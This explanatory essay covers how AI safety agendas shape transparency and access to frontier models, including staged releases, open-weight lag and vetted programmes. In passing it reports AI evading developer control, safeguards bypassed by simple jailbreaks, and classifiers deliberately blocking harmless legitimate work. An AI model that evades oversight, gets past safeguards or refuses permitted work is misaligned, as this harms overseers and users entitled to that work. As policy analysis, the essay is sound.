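# How AI safety agendas shape transparency and access to advanced AI systems

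## What transparency and access mean, and how a safety agenda could change them

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These companies, called developers, also decide who may use their models, who may study them and how much the public learns about them. The people most worried about catastrophe from AI often want developers to withhold some models, but many of them also want developers to publish more and let outsiders test more. It is hard to tell from the record whether these demands leave the public able to learn more or less about AI, because companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons, governments restrict technology in the national interest, and large models are expensive to run under any policy.

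### Catastrophic risk, long-term risk and present danger

A safety agenda is a programme of research, company policy or law that gives priority to preventing catastrophic harm from AI. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, loss of human control over AI or comparable harm. Lawmakers need something more exact. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the bar at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists the further conditions. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

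- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition appears to exclude a gang that directs a model step by step while breaking into a hospital's network, because humans are supervising the attack.

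Long-term risk is the part of catastrophic risk that people expect mainly from future systems. The phrase is ambiguous. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) distinguishes four questions that researchers combine when they use it: whether the AI capabilities exist now or later, whether the effects come soon or far in the future, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. An issue can be "near" on one question and "long" on another.

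In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not put on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its capabilities, tests and safeguards, attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at hacking. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. A footnote in the card states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risk. The card rates catastrophic risks as low. Anthropic expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty.

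Three of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions point to near-term risk, because the capability already existed, the harm would have come quickly, and the evidence for it was direct. Only the possible scale of the damage brings the case close to what people mean by long-term risk. The company also has a long-term agenda, but this restriction was a safety measure against a present danger.

Observers often treat the two as the same, partly because of how safety researchers describe their own field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, document a tendency to define the field's goal as averting catastrophe from future systems. They argue for a much wider definition that covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic literature review, finds a large body of work on the faults of current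 systems and warns that equating safety with existential risk could turn people who doubt such forecasts against safety measures in general. Timing is a poor way to separate the risks in any case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe some frontier risks as already causing documented harm and others as uncertain but possibly severe. Treating every withheld model as a response to long-term concerns would misclassify the Mythos decision.

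### Inspecting, evaluating and using

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a model or its developer, to the public or to a named body such as a regulator. Access is the ability to use a model or examine it directly. A company can provide one without the other, by publishing hundreds of pages about a model that no outsider can use or examine, or by selling a model to millions of people while publishing almost nothing about it.

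Access can mean using a model, evaluating it or inspecting it. Using a model means getting work out of it. Evaluating it means testing what it can do and how it fails. Inspecting it means looking at what it consists of and how the developer made it, including its internal numbers, training data and code. A programmer who wants help with a bug only needs to use the model, while a researcher who wants to know why it gives a certain answer may need to see inside it. People disagree about how much of a model's internals evaluators need to see.

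Almost anyone could use ChatGPT in late 2022, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI could examine the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) classes it with the image generator Midjourney as a hosted system, meaning that the developer runs the model on its own servers and users can generally do little more than enter a request and see the result. Many outsiders probed ChatGPT this way, but they could see only its answers. The public could not use Mythos Preview, but Anthropic gave outside groups, including government organisations, access to test it for hacking ability, loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with weapons. Anthropic also published a system card of more than 240 pages, its first for a model not on general sale. The public could therefore read far more about Mythos Preview than about many products on open sale, though only in the developer's own account.

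### The range of release

In practice, a trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, fine-tune it (train it further) and remove its safeguards. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the file.

Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let users send requests and receive answers through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the requests. This arrangement is known as structured access. The developer can monitor what users do, slow their requests or cut them off. It can also change the model without notice, which makes it harder for researchers to repeat earlier experiments.

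Solaiman arranged the options as a gradient of six levels, drawing on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Receive the system in steps while the developer studies its risks | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months of 2019 |
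| Hosted | Type requests and read the results | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Build software on the model and sometimes fine-tune it, under the developer's eye | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights, often without the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Obtain every component, including data and code | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

At any of the middle levels, the developer can open a system to everyone or gate it, admitting only people it has approved. Vetted release, the arrangement for Mythos Preview, is a gated form of structured access.

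The levels also differ in whether a developer can reverse its decision. It can close an interface quickly, but it cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. In 2022, for example, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to Solaiman, they leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

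Access can produce transparency that the developer never offered. Researchers at EleutherAI, an open research collective, used OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models sold through it. This is one reason to distinguish access from transparency, since removing an interface also prevents outsiders from learning what they could have discovered by using it.

### Why release is not yet usable access

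Solaiman later argued, with a group that included staff of the Center for AI Safety and of the open-model platform Hugging Face, that debate had focused too much on what developers release. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) groups what a person needs before a released model is useful into resources, technical usability and utility.

Running a large open-weight model can be expensive. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even in a compressed form. At about $25,000 each, the processors cost $200,000 before servers and electricity, and the uncompressed version needs at least $300,000 of processors. For the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek v3, the figure was $256,000. By contrast, anyone with an account could query Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic did not release, for $3 per million tokens (fragments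 of words) sent and $15 per million received. These prices date from early 2025 and will have changed.

A small laboratory can avoid this expense by paying another company to host the open model. Hosted access to Llama, for example, sold for $5 and $16 per million tokens. But a customer who only buys answers from a host can't see any more of the model's inner workings than a customer of a closed model can. To get the full benefit of open weights, someone still has to buy or rent the machines and know how to run them. Smaller models make this easier but are less capable. A reduced version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, for instance, ran on a personal computer.

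Access also depends on a user's skill, location and language. Developers block some regions outright, and documentation may be too thin for research. In the comparison by Solaiman and colleagues, the languages listed for DeepSeek v3 include Amharic, but the eight listed for Llama do not, so the two models offer an Amharic speaker quite different things despite being at the same level of release.

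Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population used AI, while the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures were published two months before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, so that decision cannot explain the gap. Most of it must have causes other than the recent withholding of top models.

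### Telling a safety agenda's effects from other causes

A safety agenda can increase transparency and some kinds of access while restricting others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safeguards that a system of oversight might encourage, including telling the public about a model's risks and test results, giving models to government for testing before release, and monitoring users for illicit requests. The first would increase transparency, and the second would give government more access. Monitoring is hard to combine with open weights, because a developer often cannot watch what people do with a model on their own machines. Ball was not calling for closed models, since he thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed their added risk, but a developer that treated monitoring as an absolute requirement would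 not release its weights.

When people outside a company cannot inspect, evaluate or use a model, the causal question is therefore how much of that is due to safety concerns and how much would have happened anyway. Causes other than safety also have a strong effect on transparency and access.

- **Trade secrets.** A developer that reveals its methods helps its competitors. One current worry is distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November 2026 that stronger defences against distillation and the hiding of models' written reasoning were making life harder for Chinese developers. Hidden reasoning is a loss to outside safety researchers as well, who might want to read it for signs of misbehaviour.
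- **National security.** In July 2026 Constantin, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **Lawsuits.** Training data may contain copyrighted or private material, and a developer that publishes its dataset may be handing evidence to the people who would sue. Litigation can also force data open, since courts can order disclosure to the other side.
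- **Computing cost.** Serving a large model to many people takes scarce hardware, and a developer may ration it for that reason alone.

Some of these overlap with safety. For example, a government that limits a model because of its hacking ability is acting on both national security and a danger that safety researchers care about, and the published reasons may not be enough to tell the two apart.

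Three tests help, and they are more persuasive when they agree. One is the reason the decision-maker gives. OpenAI wrote in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A stated reason deserves some weight, particularly when the decision costs the company sales, but companies know that citing safety sounds better than admitting to a shortage of processors. The details are often more informative than the headline, as with Anthropic's footnote on Mythos Preview. California's law may supply more such detail. It lets developers redact parts of their safety documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the Assembly committee notes that they must describe the justification as far as those concerns permit.

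Another test compares developers strongly committed to a safety agenda with less committed ones. If both behave alike, the agenda probably does not drive the behaviour. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, all available only through an API, with their weights withheld. If Alibaba gives catastrophic risk less weight than Anthropic does, safety cannot be the whole explanation for closed weights. One month's releases from four companies are limited evidence, but Solaiman found that large companies were already moving towards closed systems in the years up to 2022, and thought that both the risks of powerful models and the resources of large companies might explain it.

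The hardest test is to ask what would probably have happened without the safety concern, because it requires a judgement about events that did not occur. Sometimes a developer's own product line provides most of the answer. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of trusted partners. TecAdmin reports that the two cost the same by the November versions, so price does not determine which customers get which. Without the safety concern, Anthropic would presumably have sold the unrestricted version to everyone. It would very likely still have sold it through an interface and kept the weights to itself, as its competitors did. The safety concern therefore accounts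 for the blocked functions and the approved list of customers, but probably for little of the secrecy around the model itself.

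## The argument for restricting release, and the case against it

The case for holding back a dangerous model, or at least its weights, depends on four premises:

1. Some AI capabilities can help people cause catastrophic harm.
2. Wider access raises the chance of misuse by more than it strengthens society's defences.
3. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.
4. A restriction can hold for long enough to matter.

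The argument for restricting release depends on all of its premises. Restriction would make people less safe if wider access mainly helped defenders, and it would achieve almost nothing if a rival published an equally capable model the following week. Hardly anyone disputes that published weights can't be recalled, so critics mostly challenge the other premises.

### Where the argument came from

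An early argument for restricting release was about competition more than misuse. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged that openness would mostly do good in the short term. He worried about the period when developers come close to building very advanced AI. If they share source code and scientific results, several may get there at about the same time, and a developer that slows down for safety could lose to one that does not. But he thought openness about safety methods and developers' goals was plausibly good in the long run too. The combination of less access and more disclosure, which many people worried about catastrophe now recommend, therefore goes back at least to 2017.

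Elizabeth Seger and colleagues focused on misuse in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks.) They argued that developers might soon build models too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, because malicious users could remove the safeguards and train the models further for their own ends. They also thought developers could get some of the benefits of open source in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers controlled access.

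In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang extended the argument for restricting release from companies to states, borrowing the term "nonproliferation" from nuclear policy. Under their plan, governments would track advanced AI chips, developers would guard the weights of the most capable models against theft, and safeguards would stop users from getting help with weapons. The nuclear comparison suits chips better than weights, because chips, like enriched uranium, are physical goods that are hard to make. Anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them, so a single leak is enough to end nonproliferation for that model.

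### GPT-2 as a first test

OpenAI acted on this kind of reasoning in February 2019. It published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, a model that continued any passage of text it received, and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. These harms fall far short of catastrophic risk as California's law defines it. But OpenAI also described the decision as an experiment for a field that would one day have more dangerous models to publish.

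The versions differed in their number of parameters (weights). OpenAI published the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and shared larger versions with outside partners. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the earlier ones.

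Critics objected from the start. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI restricted the release, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

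The apparent lack of misuse can support either side. The staged release may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI could not see what most users did with the weights, so it might have missed some misuse. The replication is firmer evidence, and it counts against the fourth premise, at least for a model that two people could afford to rebuild. Frontier models now cost far more to train, so the main threat to a restriction is well-funded rival companies rather than a pair of graduates.

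Some of those rivals now stage releases too. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, published test scores for its model GLM-5.3 in 2026 but released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to find some problems with a model, but it gives the rest of the world very little time to prepare for the model.

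### How much a model adds to existing danger

A model can give accurate information about a deadly virus without making anyone less safe, if the same information is on Wikipedia. Critics of restriction therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it:

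1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those baselines.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues graded seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One was the cybersecurity analysis by Seger and colleagues, which they judged to lack an account of existing risk, evidence of marginal risk and a statement of its assumptions. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it does not show on its own that open models have made society less safe. Kapoor's group included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, all of which have supported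 open models, though the group wrote in a personal capacity.

The framework does not justify every release. An analysis using it found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. Users can fine-tune an open image generator on a specific person, many of the models run on an ordinary laptop, and people had already suffered harm. The analysis found low marginal risk, as of early 2024, for software that finds security flaws automatically.

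Biological weapons are a better test of the argument about catastrophe, and its steps can now be checked against experimental evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial with 153 people. The trial modelled the threat from a person with very little laboratory experience who wants to build a virus from its known genetic sequence, a procedure called reverse genetics.

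The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Neither group received a protocol, so participants had to work out the methods themselves and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

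The internet group is the baseline for existing risk. Five of its 76 members (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with 4 of 77 (5.2%) in the AI group. AI therefore gave no measurable help on the outcome that Hong and colleagues had registered in advance.

Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because they added it after seeing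 how few people had finished the core sequence.

The trial was also too small to settle the matter. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6% success rate, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere between 2% and 17%.

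The trial is less informative about defences because it supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without arousing suspicion. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack and that controls on later steps may be stronger. However, the models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests. The AI group's results are therefore a rough guide to what novices could get from an equally capable open-weight model with no working filters. Publishing a closed model's weights would add about as much risk as the difference between the two groups if the model's filters had worked perfectly, and less if people could already get past them.

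The trial's assumptions are its main limitation. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 arriving partway through, and developers had replaced all of these by late 2026. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might gain more because an expert can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give most novices a virologist's skills. It can't justify publishing the weights of a late-2026 model, and it gives little support for restricting one on biological grounds.

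Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also leave out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, a major concern for people with a safety agenda. If the baseline includes earlier open models, ten successive releases could each pass the test because each added only a little risk to the one before, even if the ten together added a great deal.

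### Whether access helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing a dangerous capability informs defenders as well as attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines which side gains more. The answer depends largely on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves. Computer security researchers generally favour disclosing software flaws because the maker can then fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had adopted this view without establishing that it applied to AI. A company can fix a browser with an update, but it has no comparable way to correct a person's belief in a convincing lie.

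Even in software, the balance between attack and defence may have shifted. The 2024 judgement that open models added little risk in finding security flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change this balance. The last assumption looks doubtful after the appearance of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts the two among the largest jumps it has observed since it began testing models for hacking ability in 2023.

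An experiment with the Firefox browser shows how disclosure can help attackers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from these fixes to find the flaws and build working attacks. It did so for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Skilled attackers could always do this by hand, but now that a freely available model can do it cheaply, defenders have less time to get every user updated after publishing a fix.

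In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should aim for resilience, meaning society's capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, rather than rely on nonproliferation. They expect nonproliferation to fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. They also consider it brittle, because a society that depends on keeping AI out of the wrong hands may have few other defences when someone obtains it anyway. They add that restriction concentrates power.

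The most practical argument against restricting release is that defences belong in systems such as email and browsers rather than in the model. A model can't reliably distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. But an email provider can detect that one account is sending the same message to a million strangers, and a browser can warn a user who clicks on a suspicious link. These defences also work against attackers who use no AI, or who use a model from a country with no restrictions.

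Resilience is most convincing where society can survive some failures and learn from them. Banks and email providers, for example, have improved their defences against fraud over years of dealing with it. An engineered pandemic leaves much less room to learn from experience, because a single successful attack could kill millions. People therefore have good reason to favour resilience if they expect AI-assisted attacks to resemble fraud, and to want restriction as well if they think the attacks could resemble an engineered pandemic. The two policies can run side by side, though they compete for money and political attention.

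### Irreversible release and structured access

If nobody can recall published weights, a developer has a reason to wait even when it is unsure about the danger. It can still publish them later if its worries prove unfounded, but once it publishes, it cannot reverse the decision when it learns more or, as AISI notes, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness.

A developer that delays releasing a model can still offer structured access in the meantime. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) presents this as a way to keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation while leaving safe ones available. The developer must limit what people can do with the system and prevent them from getting around those limits by altering the system or working out how it is built.

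How well restricting release works depends on the safeguards, which are far from perfect. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, citing research showing that users of some closed models could weaken the safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. More recent tests by Anthropic suggest that closed models' safeguards can still be much harder to bypass than those of open models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so an independent replication would be more persuasive.

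Reversibility also has drawbacks for users. A developer that can withdraw a dangerous model can also withdraw a harmless one, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers of closed models regularly retire them. Open weights stay the same as long as someone keeps a copy. A hospital can run them on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Some safety research also requires open weights, including part of AISI's own work. Structured access can make up for some of this if developers admit researchers generously, but the developers still decide who counts as a researcher, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) points to the risk that such programmes entrench existing inequalities.

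### How far open models trail

The fourth premise is the easiest to check with numbers. Open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed ones, so that lag is a rough measure of how long a restriction on weights can stay effective before someone else publishes a comparable model.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates made at different dates. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability, and its May 2026 comparison put the average delay since January at four months. AISI tested only hacking ability, using 70 short tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks. Lyptus Research, a private firm, also measured hacking ability, using 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Two newer estimates come from Barry's *Open-weight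 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The latter uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Date | Ability measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General, average | About 3 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Hacking | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
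| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General, leading open model | 64 days at release |

In all the estimates, the delay is a matter of months, but there is no clear trend. AISI found that it narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months with GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026. Barry's later figure is at the top of that range, but he used a different index, so the delay may not have grown. In Raschka's list of major releases, the delay goes up and down. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, and 95 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

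The delay also depends on the difficulty of the task. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also gave it a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a real company might have.

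When progress is fast, a delay of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were also 5.7 months behind closed ones. Open models could therefore handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed models could. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models.

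Raschka's figure of 64 days is the shortest. He compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December, with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. This excludes models that developers kept private or gave only to approved users, so it makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are when developers hold back their best work. By 3 December, the delay had reached 93 days, but only because a month had passed since Kimi's weights came out.

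The same comparison shows why nonproliferation would need international agreement. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release, compared with 64 for its Chinese rival. A US ban on American companies publishing weights would not have changed the 64-day delay. Chip controls are meant to slow foreign developers, but they have less effect once a model exists and becomes small enough to run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

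### What the delay buys

A simple sum helps to show when a few months are worth having. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring benefits worth *b* per month and cause expected harm worth *h* per month. If the developer holds the weights back for *D* months, until somebody else publishes a comparable model, society gives up *bD* in benefits and avoids *hD* in harm. Defenders also get time for work that will reduce the harm after the other model arrives. Call the value of that work *R*. The restriction is worthwhile if:

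(*h* − *b*) × *D* + *R* > 0

If defenders do nothing, *R* is zero and the restriction only postpones the harm. Postponing a large harm still has some value, but it does not make the world safer after the delay ends. *R* also does not grow steadily with time, because repairs protect users only once they are installed. A restriction that ends just before the repairs reach users may therefore prevent very little harm, and extending it by a month could prevent a lot.

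Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of what defenders can do. Anthropic gave it to approved organisations in April 2026, and their number eventually reached about 200. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Fasano and colleagues present this as a successful head start, since the defenders found the flaws before Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model with similar skills, became publicly available in August.

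The head start was real, but its value is harder to establish. Users may have installed repairs for far fewer than the 10,000 flaws that defenders found. After late May, software makers had between two and three months to write and distribute repairs. They would have had about two weeks or less with Raschka's delay of 64 days, and around five months with a delay of seven months. Publishing repairs also carries the risk that the Firefox experiment exposed, because an attacker with a capable open model can study each repair before users have installed it.

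GLM-5.3 may not have caught up with Mythos Preview, either. Barry found that it scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Counting back from its August release gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from October, when Barry published, gives March or April. If the earlier dates are right, defenders still had some time when Anthropic's staff said that comparable models had arrived. Anthropic had an interest in making this claim because it made the restriction look useful and a competitor look careless.

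The safety agenda also accounts for only part of the delay, since Anthropic would probably have kept the weights of Mythos Preview private anyway and sold access with safeguards that stopped some attackers. Limiting the model to approved users therefore added protection only against attackers who would have got past those safeguards. It also kept the model from every defender who was not on the list, which lowers *R*.

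Software is a favourable case for restriction because companies can repair it in weeks when they have to. Biological defences usually take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, yet regulators authorised them about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which is longer than any delay in the table. If a future model gave real help with building viruses, a delay of four to seven months in releasing its weights would be most useful for measures that governments can put in place quickly, such as requiring companies that make DNA to check their customers and what they order.

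## Release to approved users only

A developer worried about one of a model's skills can sell the public a version that blocks the riskiest requests and offer a less restricted version to people it has vetted, instead of withholding the whole model. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026 with models that were good at hacking. In June the US government also began to influence who could use the newest models, first through an order to Anthropic and then through a request to OpenAI.

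### One model in two forms

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that flag requests to Fable involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation attempts. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. For approved security teams, Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity safeguards and sells the result as Mythos 5.

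Most customers lose very little by using the public version. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also lists similar scores for later versions of the pair on a test of scientific research tasks, with 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. But an average over all customers is a poor guide to how the restrictions affect people who work in the blocked fields. Someone who looks for security flaws all day could trigger the classifiers constantly.

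Anthropic also blocks many requests that it believes are harmless, which it calls a safety margin in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A trick that gets slightly past the classifiers should then unlock only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate people with legitimate work.

The biology safeguards are the most closely connected to catastrophic risk. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable, it redirected most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus is used in gene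 therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Because the safeguards covered most biology questions, a cancer researcher with an ordinary question would often get the weaker model's answer. Anthropic planned to remove the biology safeguards for a small number of researchers while leaving the cybersecurity ones in place. By November, life scientists could apply through their own verification programme.

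At launch, Anthropic charged the same for both models: $10 for every million tokens a customer sent and $50 for every million received. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much. Customers had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. Some businesses with confidential data may have found this requirement harder to accept than the price.

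### How Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview had no public version. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave it to members of Project Glasswing, a new programme to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, could ask for access through a separate programme.

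On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic reasoned in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those admitted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

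Choosing members by the damage an attack could do makes sense when places are scarce, because one repair at a large supplier protects all its customers. It also favours large organisations by design. A town's water company or a small software firm could hardly show that an attack on it would affect 100 million people, so it had to rely on its suppliers to find the flaws, which would not help with software it had written for itself.

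Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but its programme had admitted about 200 organisations. A late June report in The Indian Express put the membership at about 100. Some of the new members may not have met the security requirements by then.

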